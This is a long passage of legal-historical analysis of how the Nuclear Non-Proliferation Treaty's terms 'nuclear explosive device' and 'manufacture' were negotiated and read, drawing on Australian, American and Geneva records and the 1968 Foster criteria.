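In laser fusion, lasers heat and compress a tiny pellet of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until their nuclei fuse and release energy. Researchers hope to generate electricity this way, and weapons laboratories use laser fusion to study the physics of thermonuclear bombs. Zerriffi describes the largest American installation, the National Ignition Facility, as a building the size of a football stadium with roughly 200 laser beams. Its designers aimed for "ignition", the point at which the pellet gives out more energy than the lasers put in, and for releases equal to tens of pounds of TNT, well above the Department of Energy's four-pound threshold. The pellet therefore produces a nuclear explosion if that term simply means a very rapid release of nuclear energy.

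The United States addressed the problem in 1975, at the first conference to review the NPT. According to Burroughs (2023), in *Nuclear Fusion “Breakthrough”?*, its position was that the treaty does not prohibit tiny, contained laser-fusion explosions, even when a non-nuclear-weapon state carries them out, because the technology is not a "nuclear explosive device". Accounts differ on how the other parties responded. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) describes the American statement as unilateral but unopposed. Zerriffi reports that the State Department later claimed the parties themselves had decided the point.

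A decision by the parties would be a later agreement on the treaty's meaning. A statement that nobody contradicted has less weight, although according to Hood, silence can bind a state if the circumstances called for an objection. The American case is stronger here than for the 1967 interpretations, because parties would be expected to object at a review conference to a reading they thought wrong. Still, a delegation might have stayed silent because the technology was new and its own country had no such lasers.

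The exemption also fits the United States' original reason for banning civil devices, which was that anyone who owned one could use it as a bomb. Nobody can do that with a pellet that explodes only inside a building full of lasers. American and French officials said that the only way to use the National Ignition Facility as a weapon would be to drop it on somebody. So an object's usefulness as a weapon matters, even though its owner's purpose does not. The pellet's explosion was in effect the harmless nuclear explosion that Japan and Italy had wondered about, and the United States allowed it by not counting its source as a device.

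Zerriffi finds the joke about dropping the building ridiculous because he worries about where the research could lead. If laser experiments proved that fusion can ignite without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, they might encourage work on a pure fusion weapon, which would need neither. Such a weapon would plainly be a nuclear explosive device, but the experiments leading to it would not. Still, his legal objection concerns the CTBT, and he accepts that the NPT's ban on devices poses no obvious problem for the facility. Burroughs likewise argues that an exemption for devices cannot determine what "explosion" means in a separate treaty.

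### Why the term has caused little trouble

Few real objects are borderline cases of a "nuclear explosive device". A power reactor releases its energy over years and a bomb in less than a millionth of a second, and engineers have had little reason to build anything in between. The main exceptions, very small test explosions and laser fusion, need rare skills and costly equipment. The biggest laser facilities in the dispute belong to the United States and France, which Article II does not bind. Civil explosives were the one gap that several governments openly wanted to use, and the drafters closed it by adding the words "other nuclear explosive devices".

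"Manufacture" has no comparable gap between clear cases, because the steps toward a finished bomb are small and most have some civil use. Canada's lawyers could settle the warship question from the treaty's wording, but they could say only that the answer on weapons research depended on how broadly one interprets "manufacture".

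## Why the negotiators left "manufacture" undefined

An early draft of the NPT, the Soviet Union's *U.S.S.R. Draft Treaty on Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1965), also banned the work leading up to manufacture, which would have made the exact breadth of "manufacture" much less important. Moscow submitted the draft to the UN General Assembly on 24 September 1965. In it, states without nuclear weapons promised not to "create, manufacture or prepare for the manufacture" of them, alone or with others, at home or abroad. They also promised not to obtain research information from the nuclear powers that could help them make or use such weapons. A government that hired physicists to design a bomb would have broken its promise even if it had not yet made any parts.

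### How the ban on preparation disappeared

The Soviet Union was thinking mainly of West Germany, which had promised in 1954 not to manufacture atomic weapons on its own territory. Shaker suggests that the Soviet drafters had this promise in mind when they extended the ban to cover work in other countries. They were more worried about the joint NATO nuclear force that the United States was proposing. *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (Selezneva, 2025) describes Soviet fears that this force would give West German crews access to American missiles.

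The American amendments of March 1966 also mentioned preparation, but only in the rules on assistance. They barred anyone from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state prepare to manufacture a bomb, but let the state prepare by itself.

When the two superpowers submitted their identical drafts in August 1967, neither place mentioned preparation any longer. States now promised only not "to manufacture or otherwise acquire" the forbidden devices, a phrase Switzerland quoted in its comments that November. Shaker concludes that a non-nuclear-weapon state may even seek a nuclear power's help with work that falls short of manufacture. Canadian government lawyers told Australia much the same in April 1968.

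The words about preparation disappeared while the United States and the Soviet Union were settling Articles I and II largely between themselves. The two had long argued over access to nuclear weapons inside NATO. Once the Soviet Union had a compromise on that, it may have given up the words easily, since a West German bomb programme would sooner or later breach the ban on manufacture anyway. In May 1968, American officials said the United States had decided "at an early stage" not to try to ban all research that might contribute to a weapon. That explanation only partly fits the March 1966 amendments, because American negotiators would hardly have proposed a ban on helping with preparation if they had thought the idea too vague to apply.

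### Sweden asks where the ban should begin

In February 1966, while the Soviet wording was still under discussion, Alva Myrdal, Sweden's delegate to the Geneva disarmament committee, asked what it would mean in practice. She compared manufacture to a long ladder with many rungs. A ban on the last rung alone would come very late. But a ban on the lowest rungs would mean probing the early thinking of politicians and the laboratory work of scientists, which she thought would be difficult and widely unwelcome. She asked whether the negotiators could find "a middle link" to ban instead. (Shaker's footnote dates the speech to 1968, but this must be a slip. She spoke at the committee's 243rd meeting, and the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Commission's *Final verbatim record of the 244th meeting* (1966) dates the next one to 1 March 1966.)

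Sweden had already tried to draw such a line for its own scientists. According to Bergenäs, Swedish weapon designers had mastered implosion, the technique of squeezing a nuclear core with conventional explosives, by the late 1950s. In 1958 the government banned research and development on nuclear weapons but still allowed research on defending the country against them. The two overlap, because knowing how a nuclear detonator works helps a defender. Bergenäs therefore finds it hard to say exactly when Sweden's weapons work stopped, although he is sure it had stopped by the time the country signed the NPT. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, in Physics Today, dates the signing to 19 August 1968. If one government could not draw a clear line for its own scientists, a treaty among more than a hundred was unlikely to draw a clearer one with the word "manufacture".

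Much of the Geneva debate about manufacture was over who should stop, so it did not clarify when manufacture starts. India, Brazil and Sweden objected that the ban did not apply to the five nuclear-weapon states. India argued that those states' growing arsenals were the real problem and proposed that the treaty's first article ban production by everyone. The two superpowers replied that the treaty could not wait for agreement on disarmament.

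The governments that did discuss the meaning of the word mostly wanted to know that their civil industries were safe. In its note of November 1967, Switzerland listed activities that it took to be outside the ban when a state carried them out for civil purposes:

- mining uranium
- enriching uranium
- extracting plutonium from nuclear fuel
- making fuel elements or heavy water

Switzerland suggested that the drafters could confirm this reading. In May 1968 Japan asked for similar freedom to work on fusion reactors and to run two kinds of reactor experiment. One used a fast critical assembly, a low-power set-up for studying chain reactions driven by fast neutrons. In the other, engineers deliberately let a reactor's power surge. Japan's list makes it harder to justify starting the ban at an intermediate step, because these experiments can teach physicists things that also matter in a bomb.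 Neither government proposed a step at which the ban should begin.

The two drafting powers were also reluctant to add clarifications to the text. In September 1967 Egypt (then the United Arab Republic) proposed that each nuclear-weapon state promise to keep its companies and other private bodies from taking part in anything Article I forbids. Its delegate argued that such an important treaty should not depend on differing interpretations or national legal systems. The Soviet Union replied that the existing wording was broad enough, and the United States said its own laws already gave the government control of weapons work. Egypt did not insist. Although this question was much simpler than the meaning of "manufacture", the two powers still preferred to address it in speeches rather than in the treaty.

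### Australia asks Canada and the United States

Australia pressed the question harder than most, because part of its government wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. In a top-secret paper of March 1968, the Australian Atomic Energy Commission (1968) advised ministers on how to make that option "more meaningful". It suggested a nuclear power programme and "a modest research effort on uranium enrichment and nuclear weapons design". It estimated that Australia would need at least seven years to produce atomic weapons outside the treaty, assuming it designed the weapon and produced the material at the same time.

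The paper also shows how little a nuclear plant reveals about its owner's intentions. The Commission estimated that a power reactor with an electrical output of 250 megawatts, together with its supporting facilities, would cost $75 million and yield 26 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs, while Australia sold the electricity. The same reactor could yield up to 240 kilograms, enough for thirty bombs, if its operators accepted less electricity. The Commission had also begun research on gas centrifuges, and its stated reason was to produce fuel for civil reactors.

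Yet the Commission read the treaty strictly, advising that joining it would bar Australia from work on "the development of knowledge" relevant to the design of nuclear weapons. This is close to what the 1965 Soviet draft would have meant, although the ban on preparation was no longer in the text by then. The people who most wanted the weapons option had a reason to read the treaty this way, because they were arguing against joining it.

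Australian diplomats put seven questions to the Canadian government, which replied in writing on 19 April. Its lawyers said the treaty's effect on weapons research depended on how broadly "manufacture" was read. They were more definite that research for a peaceful purpose would remain lawful under Article IV, even if it was also significant for making a nuclear explosive. If intent mattered at all, they said, each party would have to decide for itself whether conduct that inspectors revealed was a violation.

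Bailey also commented from Ottawa that the Canadians regarded the question of where manufacturing begins and ends as essentially one for technicians. But the lawyers had received little help from their technicians, and suspected that the technicians would disagree among themselves if made to answer. This is a lawyer's guess, reported second-hand, and nobody seems to have tested it. Still, it counts against the American negotiators' hope, expressed in March 1966, that technical experts could supply the treaty's definitions later. Experts can describe each step from uranium to a bomb, but technical knowledge does not determine how many of those steps a government should be free to take.

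Australian officials had meanwhile been arguing among themselves. On 22 April, Pritchett (1968) reported in *Minute from Pritchett to Plimsoll* that the Atomic Energy Commission's position had moved considerably, though he could not tell whether this was because of American persuasion, his own colleagues' questions or new instructions. The Commission still opposed even signing until a very late stage. Pritchett wanted Australia to tell the United States that it was troubled about giving up the option of acquiring nuclear weapons, and that the treaty might interfere with peaceful research. He also wanted the Americans to put their assurances about how the treaty would be interpreted in writing, as they had offered to do.

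By early May the government had settled on a far more permissive reading than the Commission's. On 6 May the Department of External Affairs (1968) cabled Patrick Shaw, its ambassador at the United Nations, that Australia considered any research, production or manufacturing process lawful if it had "a purpose other than the manufacture of an explosive device". The department conceded a "grey area" in what would count as actually manufacturing such a device.

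The claim can be read in two ways. If a process only has to be capable of serving another purpose, a state could do nearly everything short of assembling the bomb, since most of the steps have a possible civil use. If the state must actually be pursuing the other purpose, the claim permits less, but outsiders would have to find out what its officials intend. Neither reading deals well with mixed motives. The Commission's centrifuge research had a real civil purpose and also kept the weapons option open, and Australia's formula would apparently have allowed it because of the civil purpose, however much the weapons option mattered.

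American officials advised Australia not to raise the meaning of "manufacture" in the General Assembly, saying a discussion there would be "unhelpful and perhaps damaging from the Australian standpoint". The danger was probably that the Soviet Union or one of Australia's neighbours would publicly insist on a strict reading, which would make it harder for Australia to rely on a lenient one. The United States also wanted a quiet debate, so that the Assembly would endorse the draft without reopening it. Australia promised to consider the advice carefully and to make no statement in the Assembly before it had an American reply. It also pointed out that if it had to rely on what American officials would tell the US Senate about the word, it should ratify only after the United States had done so.

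On 13 May, the American ambassador Adrian Fisher replied by handing Shaw a written statement, and Shaw sent the full text home the same day (Shaw 1968, *Cablegram from Shaw to Department of External Affairs*). The statement gave some guidance on what the United States would count as manufacture, including prototypes and parts useful only in a nuclear explosive, and explained why there would be no definition. The cables show one government answering another's private questions after advising it not to ask them in public. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a blog on nuclear policy, therefore seems to overstate the guidance's standing when it says that the guidance came out of considerable debate in the negotiations and that agreement was eventually reached on it.

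### The American reasons

Fisher's statement gives three reasons. A ban on all research and development that might contribute to a nuclear explosive would have restricted civil nuclear energy too much. It would also have presented "enormous verification problems". Finally, people can imagine so many hypothetical situations that no definition unconnected to specific facts could deal with them all.

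The point about civil energy is strongest for enrichment and plutonium separation, which countries with reactors were not going to give up. But it is a reason against banning all contributing research, and the Soviet draft had not gone that far. It said a state's own scientists could not "prepare for" manufacture, and a company that enriches uranium for a power station is not preparing to manufacture a weapon in the usual sense of the words. The drafters could also have banned narrower work, such as designing a nuclear warhead, with little effect on the power industry. Some reactor research would still have come close to the line, as Japan's list shows. Protecting civil energy was therefore a good reason to keep a ban on preparation narrow, but a weaker reason to leave it out entirely.

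Verification was difficult because a few physicists with a computer can do a great deal of design work without touching the nuclear material that inspectors track. Myrdal, who wanted the ban to apply before the final act of manufacture, saw the same problem. Yet Article II already contains promises that inspectors cannot check, such as the one not to "seek" help with manufacture. The American guidance also treats the purpose of an activity as evidence of a breach, and purpose may be even harder for inspectors to establish than the activity.

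Governments sometimes proposed bans on weapons development without inspections to enforce them. In September 1969 the Soviet Union proposed a draft convention in which states would promise not to "develop" chemical or biological weapons, relying on national laws and consultation between the parties. Such a ban still gives other governments grounds to object when a defector or a leaked document reveals a programme. But a state that observes an unverifiable ban may fear that its rivals are cheating, and in the 1960s that fear would have been greatest about nuclear weapons. The verification problem explains why the United States did not want to promise that inspectors would find all weapons research, but not why the treaty could not say whether such research was forbidden.

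Of the three arguments, only the one from unforeseen cases applies to every possible definition. It is partly right, because nobody in 1968 could have listed every experiment that a future weapons programme might use. But a treaty can give examples without claiming that they are complete. Fisher's statement does this a few lines later, with examples of what would and would not count as manufacture, and the negotiators could have put something similar in an annex. The Swiss list of permitted activities already overlapped with the American one.

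Another weakness of preferring to judge specific facts is that somebody has to judge them, and the NPT leaves that to the parties. Canada's lawyers naturally concluded that each party would decide for itself, but then a state under suspicion would judge its own conduct, and its rivals would reach their own verdicts.

The timing is another reason to treat these explanations with caution. American officials wrote them down nine months after the two superpowers had submitted their identical drafts and seven weeks before the treaty opened for signature. They were trying to persuade a hesitant ally to join, and any new definition would by then have meant bargaining again with the Soviet Union over an article that had taken years to agree. Fisher's statement omits this difficulty, which may have mattered as much as the three reasons it gives. The same document does include a warning, about safeguards,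 that asking for more interpretations could upset a "delicate compromise".

### Whether vagueness helped hesitant states to sign

A more political explanation is that an undefined word suited states that were hedging, which wanted to join the treaty but stay able to build a bomb later. If nobody spelled out that weapons research was forbidden, such a state could sign and continue some of it. The cables give this some support. Australia was hedging, and Washington, which knew Australia was worried about the treaty, advised it to keep the question out of the General Assembly. The undefined word also let governments that read it differently support the same text. Switzerland could assume that civil fuel production was allowed, and Australia could assume the same of any process with another purpose, without either having to win a vote on it.

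But the Australian record also contains good evidence against this explanation. Australia's Atomic Energy Commission took the undefined word to cover design research and opposed signing. Pritchett and his colleagues wanted the doubt removed in writing before their government committed itself. A state that fears its neighbours' accusations gains little from a word they can read as strictly as they like. Australia was attracted by a private assurance from the United States, its main ally, that particular activities were lawful, and the United States could have given the same assurance if the treaty had defined the word.

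The cables come from the last months of the negotiations, so they are also weak evidence of what the drafters intended when they dropped the words about preparation in 1966 or 1967. The vagueness probably made the treaty easier to accept for some governments that were content not to ask what "manufacture" covered. But it seems more likely to have been a by-product of the superpowers' bargain than a way to attract governments that wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. It did not bring Australia in quickly. Australia signed in February 1970, almost two years after it received the American reply, and ratified in January 1973.

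## The 1968 American test for "manufacture"

Fisher's statement of 13 May 1968 was the American answer to Australia's question about what would count as the "manufacture" of a nuclear explosive device. That July William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee nearly the same text. People who write about the NPT sometimes call the test the Foster criteria.

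American officials knew why Australia was asking. The Nautilus Institute's *Australia nuclear proliferation history*, a collection of extracts from government papers, includes a cable that Dean Rusk sent on 6 April after talking to John Gorton, the Australian prime minister. Gorton was deeply worried about giving up the nuclear option for as long as 25 years, and said that Australia could not rely on the United States for nuclear weapons under ANZUS, the two countries' security treaty with New Zealand. On 24 April George Bunn, of the arms control agency, described a meeting with staff of the Australian Atomic Energy Commission, who were confident that they could make a nuclear weapon and wanted to be able to do so at very short notice in case India or Japan did.

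### The two texts

The guidance has five parts:

1. Facts indicating that the purpose of an activity was to acquire a nuclear explosive device "would tend to show non-compliance".
2. Building an experimental or prototype nuclear explosive device is manufacture.
3. Producing single-use components, meaning parts that could only have relevance to a nuclear explosive device, is also manufacture.
4. Safeguards on an activity help to allay suspicion, but they do not settle whether the activity complies with the treaty.
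5. Some activities are not breaches in themselves if a state carries them out under safeguards. They are uranium enrichment, the stockpiling of fissile material for a peaceful programme, work on plutonium-fuelled reactors (including research on plutonium metal), and work on fast breeder reactors, which produce more fissile material than they consume.

Foster's version appears in the hearing record as an "extension of remarks", a written addition in response to questions about nuclear explosive devices. Shaker quotes its key passages, which contain all five parts mostly word for word, with a few small differences. Foster also repeated that a comprehensive definition was not possible.

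| Passage | To Australia, May 1968 | To the Senate, July 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Test devices | "an experimental or prototype nuclear explosive device" | "an experimental prototype nuclear explosive device" |
| Components | Those that "could only have relevance" to a device | Those that "would only have relevance" to a device |
| Position of these two examples | In the main text | In brackets |
| Why no general definition would work | It would be "unrelated to specific factual situations" | It would be "unrelated to specific fact situations" |

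Two of these differences could matter in a dispute. The first is that the Australian text covers experimental devices as well as prototypes. If scientists built a crude assembly to check a theory and never meant to copy it, it would be an experimental device but arguably not a prototype, so Foster's wording might not cover it. The second difference, between "could" and "would", affects components. Under the Australian wording, a government might defend making a part by naming a civil use it could have, even if nobody would ever use it that way. Foster's wording depends on how somebody would realistically use the part. But nobody seems to have based an argument on either difference, and both may be copying errors.

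The brackets may have had more effect. In Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008), the physicist James Acton observes that most people who cite the Foster criteria quote only the sentence about purpose. Without the bracketed examples, the test appears to be entirely about a government's intentions, and a reader would not learn that making either of two kinds of object counts as manufacture, whatever the owner says about it.

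### Purpose as evidence

The phrase "would tend to show" is language from the law of evidence. Under the test, a weapons purpose is evidence against a state, but it does not define manufacture. An official who buys a physics textbook because he hopes his country will one day build a bomb has a weapons purpose but has not manufactured anything.

Both texts introduce the prototype and the component with no other use with the word "Thus", which makes them applications of the sentence about purpose. Nobody builds a prototype nuclear explosive except as a step towards having nuclear explosives, so other governments can establish the purpose from the prototype alone. The same is true of a component that is useless for anything else. For every other activity, they need separate evidence of purpose, such as documents, purchases or the way the work is organised.

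The American test concerns whether a state was trying to get a nuclear explosive device, whatever it meant to do with it. The test is therefore compatible with the ban on civil devices, where the negotiators had made the owner's purpose irrelevant, and with the Latin American drafters' rejection of a test of intention, since both concerned how a state meant to use a device. A government that builds a prototype to dig a canal has the forbidden purpose, because a canal charge is also a nuclear explosive device.

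In Geneva, the United States had already treated a state's conduct as evidence of its purpose. Egypt had pointed out that Article II does not expressly forbid a non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty from helping one outside it build a bomb. According to Shaker, the American delegate replied in February 1968 that such help would immediately raise a presumption that the helper was developing nuclear weapons for itself.

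The test is harder to apply to a state that wants the option of a bomb but has not decided to build one. An Australian defence policy paper of 1971, excerpted by the Nautilus Institute, found no present strategic need for nuclear weapons but recommended that the country develop its civil nuclear capacity with some regard to reducing the time it would need to acquire them. Australia had by then signed the treaty but not ratified it. By 1976 it was a full party, and that year's equivalent paper again found no need for the weapons but called for periodic reviews of the country's potential to develop them.

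Under a literal reading of the test, these papers do not show a breach, because their purpose was to keep the decision open, not to acquire a device. A stricter reader could answer that a civil programme designed to shorten the route to a bomb has the bomb as one of its purposes, even if only conditionally. The American texts do not resolve this. The literal reading is more practical, because defence ministries routinely plan for events they do not expect. If a planning paper were enough to show a breach, many governments with a nuclear industry could be accused of one. But the literal reading also lets a government come very close to a bomb as long as it postpones the decision to build one.

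Acton objects more generally that intent is impossible to determine in practice. This seems too strong. The test calls for "facts indicating" a purpose, and outsiders can sometimes find such facts in a leaked order, a defector's account or a pattern of purchases that makes sense only for a weapon. Courts routinely infer intentions from conduct, but they can compel witnesses and documents, which a suspicious neighbour cannot. The best evidence also tends to come out after a programme has ended or succeeded, so the test is likely to work better for judging past programmes than for giving warning of current ones.

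The United States also did not specify how much evidence is enough, and Foster's wording is compatible with a high standard of proof or a low one. *NPT PPT*, a set of teaching slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), quotes a permissive view on the related question of when suppliers may refuse nuclear help. On that view, they may not refuse until it is "clearly established" that the recipient will use the help to manufacture a device, and they should start from a "clear presumption" that it will not. Someone who started from that presumption would want far more than facts that "tend to show" a weapons purpose.

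### What safeguards can and cannot settle

Fisher's document says the United States would not consider the safeguarded activities "per se" to be violations. The words "per se" leave room for other evidence. If a state enriched uranium under inspection and a document then showed that the uranium was for a bomb, the inspections would not make the enrichment lawful. But the Americans did not say that enrichment without safeguards automatically breaches Article II. A state that hid an enrichment plant from the IAEA would breach its safeguards obligations under Article III. Under the test, others could also infer a weapons purpose from the concealment, though the government might have hidden the plant for another reason, such as fear of an attack.

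The list of safeguarded activities gave Australia much of what its Atomic Energy Commission wanted. According to the text that Shaw sent home, the United States also assured Australia that the treaty sets no limit on stockpiles of fissile material under safeguards, and that the IAEA's existing rules allowed a state to reject any particular inspector and did not class mines or ore-processing plants as principal nuclear facilities. On the American reading, Australia could have stored weapons-grade plutonium from a power reactor for years under inspection if the plutonium belonged to a peaceful programme, but it could not have begun to make the other parts of a bomb.

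The most surprising item is research on the properties of metallic plutonium. Bomb designers use plutonium in metal form and need to know how it behaves, so this research is closer to weapons work than running a reactor is. The Americans allowed it because reactor engineers were also interested in metal fuel. Their list does not mention extracting plutonium from used fuel, which Switzerland had asked about in November 1967, even though a state with plutonium-fuelled reactors needs a source of plutonium.

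These permissions depend partly on another undefined term, because the stockpile has to be connected with a "peaceful program". *What's Intent Got to Do With It?*, a law article on the NPT's Article IV, notes that no international guidelines exist for handling materials that are not clearly peaceful or non-peaceful, such as fuel for naval reactors. Suppose a non-nuclear-weapon state enriches uranium for a submarine. According to the article, the United States has long held that "peaceful" means non-aggressive, which could include the submarine, rather than non-military, which would exclude it. If "peaceful" did mean non-military, the uranium would fall outside Foster's list of permitted activities. Enriching it still would not be manufacture, because a submarine's reactor is not an explosive device and the state has no purpose of acquiring one. An activity can therefore be missing from the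 list without being a breach.

### Four activities under the test

A **prototype** is the easiest case. Suppose a state's engineers build a complete nuclear explosive but give it a core of natural uranium, which cannot sustain a nuclear explosion, so that they can check the conventional explosives around it. This would count as manufacture under the American test, even if the state argued that an object that cannot produce a nuclear explosion is not a nuclear explosive device. Most people would call a trial version built to prove the design a prototype, and even if it were not one, many of its parts would have no use outside a bomb. The government's plans for the finished device would not matter.

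The test is also clear for a **single-use part**, but only once everybody agrees that the part has a single use. Agreement can be hard to reach because even a plain sphere of plutonium metal, which looks like the heart of a bomb, can be used in reactor physics, where researchers bring pieces of metal together to study a chain reaction at low power. An innocent explanation is harder to sustain for a more specialized part, such as a sphere machined to fit inside a particular set of explosive charges. The American wording covers only the "production" of such parts, so it would not cover a state that bought one abroad, though that state would probably have broken its separate promise in Article II not to receive assistance in manufacture. This piece of the test also does not cover a detailed drawing of the part, because a drawing is not a component.

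The test gives much less help with a **dual-use part bought by a military office**. Fast electronic switches, for example, can fire a bomb's detonators at the same instant, but they can also power medical machines that break up kidney stones. Buying them is therefore not manufacture in itself, and the judgment depends on evidence of purpose. A military buyer probably doesn't want them for medical machines, but armed forces also use fast switches in conventional weapons and radar. An order for exactly the number that a known warhead design requires would count against the state, especially if the same office was also buying instruments for measuring bursts of neutrons. A record showing that the switches went to a missile-testing range would count in its favour. Safeguards don't help here, because the purchase involves no nuclear material. Other governments can use the test to decide what kind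 of fact to look for, but two of them could look at the same file and disagree in good faith.

The test is hard to apply to a **computer calculation**. Suppose physicists in a government laboratory model how a shell of explosives would compress a plutonium core, and how large the explosion would be. They have built no device and produced no components, so only the test's sentence about purpose could apply. Inspectors also have no material to account for. The subject of the calculation is some evidence of purpose, since a power company has no reason to work out the explosive yield of a plutonium core. But a defence ministry might want to understand an enemy's bomb, as Sweden's did when it allowed research on protection against nuclear weapons.

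But if a captured order proved that the physicists were working towards a national bomb, the facts would indicate the forbidden purpose, which under the American sentence "would tend to show non-compliance". It would still be unclear what rule their government had broken, since nobody had made anything and Article II forbids only receiving, manufacturing or otherwise acquiring nuclear explosives and getting help to make them. The test could mean that any activity with a weapons purpose counts as manufacture, or it could be a rule for judging ambiguous acts of making, in which case a calculation could never be enough. The wording supports the first reading slightly better, because it refers to "a particular activity" without limiting the kind. But according to Fisher's document, the treaty is not meant to ban "all research and development that might contribute" to a nuclear explosive. That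 leaves room for a ban on some research, and neither American text identifies which.

### What legal weight the test has

The United States could not by itself define "manufacture" for the other parties, since one state's statement becomes part of a treaty's context only if the others accept it. Fisher gave his text to one government, and Shaw classified his cable home as confidential. Foster's text was public but came too late to inform the first signatories. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) reports that more than fifty countries signed alongside the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union on 1 July 1968. President Johnson sent the treaty to the Senate on 9 July, and the hearings followed.

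Hood's doubts about statements to one country's legislature, which she raised over the word "transfer", therefore apply here too. The case for the manufacture test may even be weaker in one respect, because the United States had at least shown the Soviet Union its 1967 interpretations of Articles I and II. Rusk repeated those interpretations at the same Senate hearings, in a passage reprinted in *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), an American law journal article. They cover bombs, delivery vehicles, allied planning, deployment and European unity, but not what a state may do in its own laboratories.

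The exchange with Egypt shows that a drafter's explanation can carry much more weight than the American test for "manufacture" does. In February 1968, while the text was still open to change, the American and Soviet delegates both told the Geneva committee that a non-nuclear-weapon state would violate the treaty if it helped another such state build a bomb. Egypt's delegate replied that their clarifications carried important weight because the two countries were the treaty's co-authors. The documents show only the United States explaining the manufacture test, and it did so privately, in writing to an ally.

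The test probably has more force between the United States and Australia than between other countries. The Americans told Australia in writing, before it signed, that safeguarded enrichment and breeder reactors would not breach Article II, so they could hardly accuse Australia of a breach for those activities alone. Neither Indonesia nor the Soviet Union had given that assurance, and either could take a stricter view.

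Foster's statement is also good evidence of what the United States believed it was ratifying. The Senate gave its consent on 13 March 1969, by 83 votes to 15, with his text in the hearing record. Article II does not bind the United States, so the test would never apply to American laboratories. But Article I forbids the United States to assist manufacture by others. By leaving enrichment and breeder reactors out of "manufacture", American officials were also protecting their country's nuclear exports from the charge that they helped somebody make a bomb. This is a reason not to treat their reading as the view of a disinterested expert, though it does not make the reading wrong.

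Acton reports that Josef Goldblat, who wrote a standard guide to arms control agreements, found that nobody had challenged the test's criteria. If Goldblat was right, this gives the test some support, since the text has been public since 1968 and the parties have met many times. But on Hood's account, silence binds a state only where the circumstances called for an objection, and governments do not normally answer written additions to the record of another country's legislature. Acton himself doubts that a paragraph of Senate testimony can settle the matter.

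Later practice is also mostly American. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation and Disarmament Agreements* (2005) relied on Foster's sentence about purpose when it judged other countries, but one party repeating its own view does not establish an agreement among all the parties. The IAEA's Board of Governors has not adopted the test. It found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005 and June 2025, but both findings concerned Iran's safeguards agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service.

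An interpreter could derive much of the test from the treaty's own words, without relying on American authority. A working prototype is itself a nuclear explosive device, so a state that builds one has manufactured one in the ordinary sense of the word. Purpose is relevant because Article IV protects nuclear work only when it is "for peaceful purposes" and conforms with Articles I and II. The permission for safeguarded enrichment also follows fairly easily from Article IV, and Switzerland had proposed much the same reading before the United States wrote its own.

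The rule on single-use components needs more support than the ordinary meaning of "manufacture" provides, because a firm that makes only piston rings manufactures car parts, not cars. The treaty's purpose provides some of that support. An article from the Arms Control Association, an American research group, argues that nonproliferation is the treaty's primary purpose, partly because Articles I and II are worded more firmly than Articles IV and VI. An interpreter who accepts this would have good reason to reject a reading that lets a state make every part of a bomb and stop just before assembly.

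The case that the treaty bans weapons research is the weakest on both counts. Article II does not mention research, and a government accused of breaking the treaty by calculation alone could quote Fisher's sentence about research in its defence.

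## Narrow and broad readings of "manufacture"

Spies (2007), in *Iran and The Limits of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, reports that the NPT's parties do not read "manufacture" and "acquire" as covering only a finished bomb, though the words suggest one. He points out that under such a narrow reading, a state could make every part of a bomb and stay within the treaty by leaving the parts unassembled. The serious disagreement is about how long before final assembly manufacture begins.

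### The narrow reading: only physical work counts

On the narrow reading, a state manufactures a bomb only when it makes the device or its parts. The argument runs as follows:

1. In the ordinary sense, to manufacture something is to make a physical object.
2. The drafters had a ban on preparing for manufacture in front of them and left it out.
3. Article IV protects peaceful nuclear research, so an unclear word in Article II should not restrict research.
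4. When states want to ban development or research, they write those words into the treaty.

The best support for the narrow reading is the ordinary meaning of "manufacture", and this does not depend on English. The French and Spanish texts use *fabriquer* and *fabricar*, and the Russian verb means "to produce". The phrase "manufacture or otherwise acquire" also helps, since "otherwise" implies that manufacture is one way of coming to have a device. However, Article II also forbids a state to receive assistance "in the manufacture" of a bomb. A foreign blueprint is surely such assistance, so design would seem to be part of manufacture. But people can help with an act before it starts. Someone who gives a burglar a floor plan has assisted the burglary, though drawing floor plans is not burglary. The narrow reading does have the odd result that a state breaks the treaty by getting a warhead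 design from abroad but not by drawing up the same design itself.

The missing words about preparation are weaker evidence than they look, because the superpowers may have dropped them as part of their bargain over NATO rather than to permit warhead research. Still, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), an American research institute, some experts and negotiators regretted that the parties had not accepted the Soviet wording. They wanted every non-nuclear-weapon state to accept a further obligation not to do nuclear weapons science. They would have had less reason for regret if Article II already clearly forbade such work. Spies also thinks "preparation" would have given more assurance, though he expects states would have had similar trouble interpreting it.

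Article IV protects research only for peaceful purposes and in conformity with Article II, so it cannot show what Article II permits. The narrow reader can still rely on the *Lotus* principle of international law, named after a 1927 judgment, that a state may do whatever no rule forbids. Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, discusses the principle in the Hudson Institute's *Misinterpreting the NPT*, a critique of a book by the law professor Daniel Joyner. Ford considers it the strongest case for a right to enrich uranium and separate plutonium, and takes it to be Joyner's claim. The Washington Examiner's *Can the NPT survive the US war on Iran?* makes similar use of Dean Rusk's statement that the treaty deals only with what is prohibited.

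The principle has some force for enrichment, which the treaty never mentions. *What's Intent Got to Do With It?* argues that the drafters deliberately kept the word out of Article IV so that both groups of states could claim a victory. But an interpreter can apply the principle only after working out what the treaty forbids, so it cannot help them choose between two meanings of "manufacture". The Vienna Convention's rules contain no presumption that an unclear duty should restrict a state as little as possible, although some older judgments took that approach and a narrow reader might appeal to it.

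Most of the useful examples from other treaties were written after the NPT, and wording chosen in 1993 or 2017 cannot settle what the NPT's drafters meant in 1968. The narrow reader's best reply is that the NPT's drafters used "research" and "development" elsewhere in the treaty, so they evidently knew the words.

### The broad reading: a bomb programme is already a breach

The broad reading starts from the treaty's aim:

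1. An interpreter must read the treaty in the light of its object and purpose, which is to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons.
2. A ban that begins at final assembly comes too late to do that.
3. The steps of a weapons programme form a single undertaking, so a state that takes the early steps in order to get a bomb has begun to manufacture it.

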